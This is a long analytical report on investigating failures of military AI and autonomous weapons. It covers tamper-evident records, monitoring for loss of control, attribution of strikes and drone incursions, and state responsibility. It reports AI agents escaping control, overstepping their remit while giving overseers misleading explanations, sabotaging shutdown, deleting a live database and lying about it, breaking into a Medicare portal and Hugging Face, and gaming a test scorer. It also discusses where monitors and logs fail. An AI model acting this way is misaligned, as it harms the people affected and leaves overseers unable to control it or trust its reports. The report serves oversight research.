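In principle, this would give OpenAI a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a malfunction. How much better depends on whether those staff can read prompts and outputs or only answer technical questions. In January Hegseth had also ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". A supplier under such a contract has less reason to demand usage records, because the customer has fewer terms to break.

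### Sealing a record for later

An army that keeps good logs can still alter them after an accusation. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, worked out a way to make such changes detectable. The treaty they had in mind would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. They considered it virtually impossible to prove in advance that a drone had no autonomous mode, so they proposed checking after an attack whether a person had been in control.

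The control station would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. Software would calculate a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record but cannot be used to reconstruct its contents. A device called a glass box would store the hash with the time of the command to attack, and the design of the device would be public.

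A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired, which would have to be later than the time recorded at the control station. It would also store the code sent from the control station, a hash of the full record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect these codes. If another country later claimed that an attack had been autonomous, the organisation could ask the state for the full record and recalculate its hash. A match would show that the record hadn't changed since the attack, and a refusal to produce the record would itself be suspicious.

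*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the scheme. Inspectors could also choose attacks at random, and would wait until the information had lost its military value, perhaps several months. Just before the attack, a drone that destroys itself would send its data to the control station, where software would calculate both hashes.

A hash can't show whether the state faked the record in the first place. An army could film an operator pressing a button that did nothing while the drone selected its own target, then seal the film, and the hash would still match years later. The second glass box makes faking harder because the times and codes at both ends have to agree, but a state that controls both ends could try to falsify them together. It could also leave some weapons out of the scheme. Altmann acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically studied how states could cheat.

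Jamming creates a different problem. In the drilling-rig strike, the link failed after a person had approved the attack. The sealed record would show the approval, but not how the drone behaved over the last kilometre. If the drone had switched to another vehicle, the record would still support the army's claim of human control. A thief who obtained the stored codes could also learn from the times alone how many attacks a force had made and when, although Gubrud and Altmann expected the thief to find only "strings of gibberish".

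The original scheme was designed to prove that a human had given a command, so it would be little help in investigating a bad recommendation from software such as Maven. A sealed record could help if it also contained the input image, the model's version and its output. Investigators could then rerun the model on the exact image it had processed, without having to trust that the army had kept the right file.

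Registers would help inspectors notice missing records. Gubrud and Altmann propose that states register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register for AI systems in general, which would link each system to an identified legal person and check its authority to act while it runs. Their architecture still needs empirical validation. A software register is also harder to police than an aircraft register because anyone with the files can make another copy.

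Sealed records need far less new technology. Armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, hashing software is widely used, and Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. The complete system still needs development and testing, and he sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. States could start without a treaty by depositing hashes with an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a recording was the original.

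## Expert studies and incident records of AI acting outside its operators' intent

Logs and sealed records help only the people an operator allows to see them. In June 2026, a five-person team at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce examined whether people without that access could use open-source methods to detect loss of control (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026, *Signals in the Noise*). The team reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber defence, arms control and human-rights investigation. They concluded that these methods are worth developing now but are "complementary, not primary". On their own, the methods can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

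### An agent that escapes and an agent that oversteps

The team used two threat models. In the first, an AI agent escapes its developer's control, copies itself to outside servers and gathers money and computing power. In the second, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to its systems and the agent exceeds its remit.

Their example of the second is a hypothetical defence ministry that lets an agent manage military supplies. The agent pursues efficiency targets, reroutes stocks according to its own threat assessments and gives its overseers explanations they accept. Months later, in combat, the ministry discovers that forward positions are short of supplies. Bollinger and colleagues consider this kind of failure more urgent because current systems already have the abilities it requires. They compare it to a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, in which a coding agent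 assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

An escaping agent has to use other people's computers, where it may leave traces. The supply agent uses only accounts and databases it has permission to use, so there is no break-in to detect. To detect a failure, someone has to compare the agent's decisions with what commanders wanted, and outsiders usually don't know either.

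Sometimes the agent may not have to overstep its authority. One interviewee, a software engineer, expected cases where people simply let AI do things "because they got lazy". The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence had a similar problem. To catch this, an investigator would have to study both the software's output and how closely people read it.

### Twelve traces, and what a closed network hides

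Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility (how easily an outsider could monitor it) and value (how much it would reveal). The last column below applies their list to a military network with no internet connection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | On a closed military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative behaviour | High | High | Only through leaks |
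| Far more work or skill than the task needs | High | High | Mostly visible to staff |
| Traffic to companies that run frontier models | Medium | High | None |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High | Visible to staff, if they check |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low; high with regulators' access | High | None unless the isolation fails |
| Procurement records, budgets and filings | High | Medium | In part |
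| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium | Rare |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium | Only after disclosure |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium | In part |
| Recognisable habits in how agents set up servers | Medium | Medium | None |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Visible to staff |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Visible to staff |

The ratings for behaviour have the weakest support because they rest on three interviews and nobody tested them on real cases. All three experts thought an agent's output was the best clue. A human attacker tends to do the minimum, such as disguising one function in a program, while an agent might disguise the entire program. They also agreed that timing was a poor clue, since an agent could operate during office hours. Their agreement is a reasonable basis for a trial, but the "high" feasibility rating is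 an opinion about events none of them had observed. A security engineer interviewed for another part of the paper said "we never really succeeded at that" about years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically.

The paper's summary is also more optimistic than its table. According to the summary, investigators can use existing open-source techniques to look for unexpected connections and copies, but the table rates the feasibility as low unless regulators provide access to private data. The table is more believable because cloud companies hold most of the relevant records.

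Outside observers can see even less when a model runs locally. An agent that uses a frontier model over the internet sends the model's provider a request for every step of its reasoning. Few companies can run such models, so one interviewee called monitoring traffic to them the most reliable detection strategy available. If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, the requests stay there, and no provider logs or bills for them. The computer can still record which files the agent opened and which programs it started, but only someone with access to the machine can read that record. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that almost no traces are visible from outside.

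A classified network has the same effect on a much larger scale. The model may run in a government cloud instead of on one machine, but its traffic stays inside the network, and an officer can't post a worrying exchange on social media. Outsiders can learn about the model only from contracts, budgets, court filings, leaks and events in the physical world. The Anthropic case showed that even the supplier may be an outsider.

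Isolating a network makes it harder for an AI agent to escape, because without an outside connection the agent can't easily rent a server elsewhere. It doesn't stop an authorised agent from exceeding its remit, since the supply records or target lists the agent could misuse are on the same network. Isolation also hides this kind of failure more than it hides escapes.

### Indicators and warning levels

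In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) set out which AI behaviour should cause alarm, using a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The method uses indicators, which are things to watch for, and indications, which are evidence that those things are happening. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

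They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- deception
- manipulation of vulnerable people or of other AI systems
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use

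In experiments, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, although clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models. In ordinary use, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its user that the deletion was irreversible.

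Tkeshelashvili and colleagues limited their study to general-purpose AI, mainly language models. Their indicators therefore suit a planning assistant better than the image-recognition model on a drone, which can mistake a drilling rig for a launcher without any scheming. They add that deceptive behaviour could go unnoticed for longer in countries at war, where continuous testing is less likely.

On their scale, Level 0 means no indications anywhere, Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments, Level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm, and Level 5 means controls have failed and corrections don't work. In February 2026 they took no position on the current level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported incidents later that year, which the Institute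 for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed at Level 2.

That assessment shows how loose the scale is. It mentions five of the seven indicators, while the description of Level 4 includes three or more in a single case. Level 2 makes sense if the five were spread over several incidents. But the criteria are joined by "and/or", so two careful analysts could assign the same evidence to different levels. A commander who wanted a rule for suspending a system would need firmer thresholds.

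### What users report

The largest collection of reports comes from ordinary users. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathers conversations with chatbots and coding agents that people have shared online. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period. In one case an AI model kept up a deception for months, and in another an agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code.

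OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's total. The monthly average for the first six months of the year was about 116.

These numbers show that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but not how often. The 698 incidents amount to about one in 260 transcripts, but people are more likely to post a conversation if something strange happened in it. The increase could reflect worse behaviour, more people using agents or more interest in posting about them. To tell these apart, researchers would need the total number of conversations, which only the AI companies know. Most incidents are far from loss of control in the strict sense, because the user noticed and could stop the system.

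METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is smaller and more selective, covering cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. When the catalogue listed 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling its monitors or erasing evidence from its logs. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on logs, but an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to be catalogued.

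### The Medicare breach

The three experts on behaviour told Bollinger and colleagues that they knew of no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous AI. The paper is dated 23 June 2026. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website four days earlier, but OpenAI says it did not yet know about the break-in.

OpenAI had given the agent a question about public medical spending as part of an internal test. The version tested lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it made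 the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file.

The portal held statistics rather than individual medical records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

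| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

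For most of the first 54 days, evidence of the Medicare breach went unnoticed in OpenAI's own records. The company found it while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, OpenAI had begun that review partly because its agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that incident, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

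The Australian government did not learn of the breach until 29 days after OpenAI did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but the agency could have closed the hole in the meantime if it had been told. OpenAI and Anthropic later told parliament that it was currently up to them whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

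The government was slow too. Its systems hadn't detected the intrusion, the email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The portal's operator could have noticed the agent's unusual requests in June, but an outside investigator searching social media for transcripts would have found nothing, because the agent was working on an internal test with no user to post about it.

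OpenAI had built the agent, was running it and held the records, advantages that a military supplier often lacks. This left little doubt about whose agent it was, though why it kept going is harder to establish.

### Whether there is a military case

No armed force or military supplier appears to have publicly acknowledged a comparable case, in which an AI agent worked around its limits. The defence ministry with the faulty supply agent is invented. The closest real events are the Minab strike and the attack by seven V2U drones, but an outdated database entry could explain the first, and pilots using the phone network could explain the second.

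The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. The Medicare breach became known because a company searched its old records and told the victim, whose government then told the public. Suppose a planning agent on a classified network had worked around a no-strike restriction. The army might never have looked for the violation, and if it had found it, it could have classified the finding. Bollinger and colleagues recommend independent audits of autonomous targeting systems, which would at least let someone outside the army look for such cases.

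## Attribution: whose system, what cause, and whether it was meant

Like OpenAI after the Medicare breach, people investigating a military failure may know whose system was responsible without knowing why it acted as it did. They may also have to judge what a hostile government intended. They need different evidence to establish the actor, the cause and the intent.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

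Even for a well-studied attack, it can be known whose system was used but not whether all the damage was meant. In 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself, did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries. Three years later the US Justice Department indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, citing code and servers that overlapped with earlier Russian operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of whose weapon it was as resolved, but finds no public record of who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine. The worldwide damage may have been the aim, a risk that somebody accepted or a mistake.

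Malik and colleagues divide the question of who acted into which state's system it was, which unit deployed it and which commander ordered the deployment. For Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, they find strong technical evidence of American and Israeli origin but no public document that names a unit or commander. With drones, investigators may also need to know whether a person or software was in control. Nobody has established this for the Kargu-2 in Libya.

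| Question | Evidence that helps | Evidence that helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Whose system was it? | Serial and contract numbers, reused code, launch point, radio signals | Denials by the parties |
| Why did it happen? | Input images, target file and its edit history, model version, approval times, reruns of the model | The crater |
| Did anyone mean it? | Orders, intercepted conversations, testimony, a pattern across many strikes | The accuracy of one hit |

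Outsiders can often collect the evidence in the first row. Most of the evidence in the second is on the operator's servers.

### A precise hit on a clinic

Suppose a missile destroys a clinic. Before studying the point of impact, an investigator considers five possible main causes and uses earlier strikes to estimate how likely each is. The missile may have missed its real target. An old database entry may have listed the clinic as a barracks, or an image model may have labelled it a command post. A hurried officer may have approved the attack without noticing warning signs in the file. Or a commander may have known the building was a clinic and attacked it anyway.

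A satellite image then shows that the missile came down within two metres of the centre of the roof. The investigator reckons that a stray missile would land so neatly only 2 per cent of the time. Under each of the other four explanations somebody aimed at the building, so the chance of such a hit is 90 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation $H_i$ after the evidence $E$:

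$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

For old data, the product is 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. The products for all five explanations add up to 0.636, so the new probability of old data is 0.225 / 0.636, or about 35 per cent.

| Main cause | Before | Chance of such a hit | After the precise hit | After the target file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed aim | 30% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
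| Old data | 25% | 90% | 35% | 77% |
| Model error | 15% | 90% | 21% | 5% |
| User haste | 20% | 90% | 28% | 14% |
| Deliberate choice | 10% | 90% | 14% | 3% |

The precise hit nearly eliminates missed aim as an explanation. The four remaining explanations share the probability it loses, and each becomes about 1.4 times as likely. The probability of a deliberate attack rises from 10 to 14 per cent, but old data is still 2.5 times as likely as a deliberate attack, just as it was before the investigator saw the image. It is therefore a mistake to infer from the accuracy of the missiles at Minab that somebody meant to hit a school.

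To change those ratios, the investigator needs evidence that is more likely under one of the four explanations than under the others. Suppose the army releases the target file, which lists the building as a barracks and shows that nobody had checked the entry for seven years. The investigator puts the chance of finding such a file at 90 per cent if old data was the cause, 20 per cent if haste was, and 10 per cent under each of the other two explanations. The last column of the table gives the result.

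Someone who trusted the attacker less could start with a 50 per cent chance of deliberate choice and shrink the other four in proportion. The precise hit would raise that figure to 60 per cent, and the target file would then reduce it to 24. So two careful people can look at the same crater and disagree by more than 40 percentage points, but the file brings their estimates much closer. It has this effect only if both believe that the army didn't write it after the strike, which sealed records are meant to guarantee.

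Real failures are harder to attribute because causes combine. An old entry may do no harm until a hurried officer approves it, and which of the two to call the "main cause" is then partly a matter of choice. Outside evidence can sometimes help too. If the same army hit six clinics in a month, both a deliberate attack and a model that confuses clinics with command posts would become much more likely explanations. But for a single strike, a better picture of the roof won't distinguish between the four remaining explanations.

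### Confident about who, unsure about why

The same gap appears in real incidents in which AI agents broke their rules. In *Deviant Machines*, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 such incidents from 2026, none of them military. They grouped the incidents into 16 entries. For each entry, they rated their confidence that an autonomous agent had performed the actions and, separately, their confidence in the stated reason.

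| Confidence | That an agent acted | In why it acted |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| Medium or mixed | 2 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

The only high rating for a cause went to a case in which pricing programs learned to keep prices up without any agreement. The case came from economic experiments, where researchers can change one condition at a time.

The largest case in the collection is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI matched the activity to its own agents four days later. The agents' purpose is still disputed, even though investigators have their messages and written reasoning. Hugging Face's analysts think an agent was looking for the answers to a test it was taking. METR found that agents mostly joined in out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick.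 According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer also checked for a particular method.

Anthropic changed its mind about a similar case, in which its models reached real companies' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In July it put most of the blame on the test set-up, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards justifying the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid write that the causal explanation changed but the attribution stayed the same.

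These ratings are two people's judgements of incidents that somebody chose to disclose. They probably also make actor attribution look easier than it is in war, since most of the evidence comes from developers who admitted that the agents were theirs. The low ratings for causes are more informative, because if a company with complete access to its own model can't determine why an agent acted, an outsider studying a burnt drone has little chance of doing so.

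Experiments can narrow down the possible causes of a failure. When researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 clearer signs that an attack was unauthorised, it attacked significantly less often, so the lack of such signs was probably part of the cause. If an army had saved both its model and the video frames, its engineers could run a similar test on the drilling rig by editing out the long tube and checking whether the model still labelled the rig a "rocket launcher". These tests would not show what a commander wanted.

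### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, about twenty Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Nobody died, but debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house near Lublin. Khomenko's *What Were Russian “Gerbera” Drones Really Looking For in Poland?* reports that the first drone crossed the border at 23:30 and that radar last detected one at 06:30.

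Even the number of drones is uncertain. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said there were 19, while *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, gives 21. In November 2025 General Klisz of Poland's armed forces said 23. He suggests in Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* that counts may have differed because some drones broke apart.

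It took little time to establish whose drones they were. Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* reports that Polish authorities and several news organisations identified the debris as Russian, probably from the Gerbera, a cheap drone usually used as a decoy. Russian officials implied that their drones couldn't fly as far as Poland. In Polskie Radio's *Experts debunk false claims about drones over Poland* (2025), Mariusz Cielma, the editor of a Polish military magazine, rejected this argument and the rumour that someone had planted the wreckage.

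Nobody has settled whether Russia meant the drones to cross into Poland. *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland* (Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand, 2025), published a week after the crossing, drew on conversations with a dozen senior American and other Western officials. One American military official put the odds that it was intentional at "50-50". A senior Western intelligence official leaned towards thinking it was an accident, and another American source agreed. A second American military official and a congressional official thought it looked intentional. Poland and Ukraine said publicly that they were convinced it was deliberate.

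Much of the public argument was about the number of drones. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, said one or two might have malfunctioned but that an accident with 19 of them "defies imagination". An electronic-warfare specialist quoted in the same Newsday report agreed that several lost drones start to look deliberate, but said intent is hard to prove.

Sikorski's argument depends on the drones straying independently. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones and each has a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland. About four should cross, and if they stray independently, the chance of 19 or more crossing is below one in ten million. But officials and analysts told Lillis and colleagues that Russian crews often program drones in bulk. If twenty drones share a route and a type of antenna, one jammer can divert them all, so twenty straying is almost as likely as one.

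Jamming could plausibly have sent the Gerberas off course. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* explains that they probably have basic satellite-navigation antennas that are easy to jam or deceive, while Russia's Geran attack drones have better ones. If jamming was the cause, the strays should have been mostly Gerberas, and they apparently were. But a planner who wanted to test Polish defences without killing anyone would also have chosen Gerberas, so their presence doesn't strongly favour either explanation. Klisz's later statement that some of the decoys carried explosives makes a harmless test somewhat less likely.

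Ukraine acknowledges that it jams drones during Russian attacks, but a senior Ukrainian official reported having "never witnessed such huge deviations" in more than three years of war. Cielma also rejected the claim that Ukrainian jamming had pushed the drones into Poland. The chief of the Belarusian general staff blamed jamming by both sides.

Accounts of the flight paths conflict. The Western intelligence official said the drones seemed lost and appeared to be trying to recover a satellite signal. Khomenko relays a claim by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that they followed major roads and radar stations towards Warsaw and Lublin. UNN's *Western intelligence cannot determine if Russian drones over Poland were accidental* (2025) cites a report in the German newspaper Die Welt that five flew straight towards a base through which NATO supplies Ukraine. Different drones may have behaved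 differently. The claim about roads is weak because a long flight across eastern Poland is likely to pass near some major road. To support it, Defense Express would have to show that the drones followed roads more closely than random flight paths would.

Poland said the drones had crossed from Belarus, which also warned Warsaw that stray drones were coming. The intelligence official took the warning as evidence of an accident, since Russia doesn't usually talk about intentional operations of this kind. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, thought the warning might have been part of the plan, in an incursion that was "intentional to make it look unintentional". This is possible, but a perfectly faked accident would leave the same evidence as a real one, so that evidence can't help anyone choose between the two explanations. Whether people believe Bendett's theory then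 depends on what they already thought of Moscow.

Every government involved had an interest in its answer to whether the incursion was deliberate. Ukraine wanted more Western help, and its intelligence service described the incursion as an attempt to weaken support for Kyiv, according to Chronicle.lu's *Ukraine Says Russia Drone Incursion Part of Pressure Plan Against West* (2025). President Trump, who was trying to end the war, said it could have been a mistake. Russia's defence ministry said it had no plans to target facilities in Poland, which would be true of either an accident or a deliberate flight by drones that had no target there.

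A middle possibility is that Russia did not aim the drones at Poland but cared too little whether they ended up there. The official who leaned towards an accident also thought that the Kremlin had become more willing to take such risks. This explanation seems the most reasonable reading of the public evidence, because it does not assume that Russia carried out a flawless deception or that it planned carefully and had remarkably bad luck.

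A smaller incident followed on the night of 23–24 November 2026, when a Russian drone entered Poland near Dorohusk and soon turned back east. Commanders had authorised their forces to shoot it down but held fire because falling wreckage could have hurt people. Deputy defence minister Paweł Zalewski found it "hard to imagine that this was a coincidence", according to UNN's *Russian drone violated Polish airspace*. Polish press sources said the drone carried cameras and thought it was probably on reconnaissance. UA.News' *The Polish Ministry of Defense stated that Russia may have deliberately directed* reports that NATO's governing council held an emergency meeting on violations of Polish airspace.

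This time there was only one drone, so Sikorski's argument from numbers would have pointed towards a malfunction. Zalewski instead stressed that drones of this type can use cameras to navigate by the terrain. This makes them harder to jam, so an accidental crossing is less likely. But he also said Poland didn't know whether the drone was armed or a decoy, and nobody has published its navigation data.

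### Deception that resembles a malfunction

Spoofing is harder to recognise than jamming, which leaves a gap in the satellite signal that a drone's log can record. In spoofing, the enemy transmits a false navigation signal, and the receiver calculates a wrong position without reporting any fault. The drone then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. Its log may show a normal flight along the planned route, although the drone was 50 kilometres away. An investigator could notice this only by comparing the logged position with another source, such as radar tracks, the drone's motion sensors or pictures of the ground.

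An enemy can deceive image recognition in a similar way. It may put a false gun barrel on a tractor near a village, hoping that an attack will embarrass the other side. The log will show a confident wrong label, as it would for a badly trained model. Rerunning the model on the saved image won't distinguish the two cases, because the model will repeat its mistake in both. Somebody has to find out whether the barrel was real and who put it there.

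The enemy may not intend the result either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfering with an opponent's AI could cause unforeseen failures and accidental escalation. If Ukrainian jamming did send Russian decoys into Poland, the drones would be Russia's and Ukraine would have helped cause the incursion, but neither country may have intended it.

A government can also call a deliberate act a malfunction. This excuse is attractive because the same government holds the records that could disprove it. But an honest government may also keep its logs secret, and so look guilty, because they could reveal how its drones navigate or which signals they can resist. A government's later actions are somewhat better evidence than its statements. Grounding the drones, paying for the damage and changing the routes are all burdensome, and a government that had planned the flight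 would be less willing to do them. If the same "fault" recurs every few weeks and nobody repairs it, the excuse becomes less believable, though carelessness would produce much the same pattern.

### State responsibility and individual guilt

The law is clearer about the responsibility of states than of people. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on state responsibility that lawyers generally take to reflect customary law. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, conclude that autonomy doesn't change this, because the rule doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the act. They write about cyber weapons, but the same article covers an army's drones, so the state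 is still responsible for an attack when software chose the target.

If a militia flies the drones, Article 8 applies instead, and the state is responsible only if it directed or controlled the operation. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice ruled that financing, organising and equipping a group was not enough to meet this test, and neither was choosing its targets.

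An act attributable to a state is unlawful only if it also breaches an obligation. Some obligations may allow for honest and reasonable mistakes. The United States suggested this after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree. A state can also plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made compliance impossible. Under Article 23, this excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. A government that sends cheap drones through known jamming near a border would find it hard to use this excuse.

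Individual guilt for a war crime generally requires knowledge or intent, and a machine has neither in the legal sense. Prosecutors could try to hold the commander responsible instead. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against those crimes. Some lawyers would argue that a commander who understands an autonomous system's capabilities should have known how it would act.

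Malik and colleagues see the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, as a serious obstacle to this argument. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior needs to have had information that put him on notice of offences, and that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The tribunal's statute was stricter on this point than the Rome Statute, so the ruling doesn't bind the International Criminal Court. It still shows that knowing generally what a system can do is very different from knowing about a crime.

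Under the stricter standard, knowing only that image models sometimes make mistakes wouldn't be enough to hold the commander in the drilling-rig case responsible. A commander who had read three reports of struck drilling rigs that month and kept the drones flying would be much easier to hold responsible. The standard could therefore give an army a reason not to investigate, because a commander can't be on notice of errors that nobody has recorded. The words "should have known" in the Rome Statute partly address this, but an autonomous system may act too fast to give the commander any warning.

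### Do claims of accident calm a crisis?

People judge accidental harm less severely when they accept that it was an accident. Roblin tested this in a dissertation with six survey experiments, two with nationally representative samples. Respondents read about civilian deaths that were intentional, foreseeable or accidental. Support for the use of force was lower the less accidental the deaths were, according to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon*. But the researcher told respondents the cause. In a real crisis, they would hear it from the government that fired and might not believe it.

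Research on denial comes closer to that situation. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus, 2024) considers three ways even an obviously false denial might reduce the pressure to retaliate. It may let the victim save face, be less insulting than an open admission, or create some real doubt about who was responsible. An earlier survey experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference in people's desire to escalate between obvious acts that the perpetrator denied and those it admitted. A side that claims an accident admits that it acted and disputes only why. The claim might therefore save face for both sides, but it can't create doubt about who fired.

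Admitting an error might itself help a country. The experiments in *Apology Diplomacy* varied whether Russia apologised for invading Ukraine and found that apologies can improve a country's image. That invasion was clearly deliberate, so the result is at most a hint that admitting an error would help.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated military accidents in games where language models played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The model learned privately that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the other side, but none did, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate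 aggression.

Payne calls this an attribution error of the kind that human leaders make, which is a little harsh on the opponents. At least 85 per cent of nuclear-level actions were exactly what the other side had chosen, so a player who assumed intent every time would usually have been right, and nobody had given it a reason to think otherwise. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* raises a separate objection to the design. Accidents could only make an action more severe, and they began only nine steps below full nuclear war, so the rule itself pushed the games towards catastrophe. Because no model ever claimed an accident, the 46 cases can't show whether an opponent would have believed such a claim.

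Wargames with human players have used a similar event. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of playing one at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, in which policy specialists advised China's president during a crisis over Taiwan. They switched on an AI defence system that had been 95 per cent accurate in tests, but required a human order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members. American politicians then demanded revenge, and the United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan. This reaction was scripted, so it shows what the game's designers expected, not what players on the American side decided.

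*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a more controlled game, in which players acted as US National Security Council officials. Before teams set the rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, the organisers randomly assigned them different information about it, which allows a fair comparison of their choices. The same method could test how teams respond to claims of accident. After a malfunction, some teams would hear nothing from the other side, some would hear only a claim of accident, and some would also receive logs and an offer of compensation.

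In the best-known real example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with precision weapons in 1999. The US government apologised and blamed outdated maps, but the Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing.

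## What happens after a failure is found

How soon a response comes after a failure depends largely on who makes it. An operator may be able to switch off a drone in seconds, and a commander can ground a fleet in hours. A supplier may need weeks or months to correct its software. Legislatures and courts usually take months or years to force a change, and states have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Disciplinary action can also come after the fighting has ended. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and the air campaign ended that June, but the CIA did not dismiss one officer and reprimand six others for the mistake until April 2000.

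### Switching a system off

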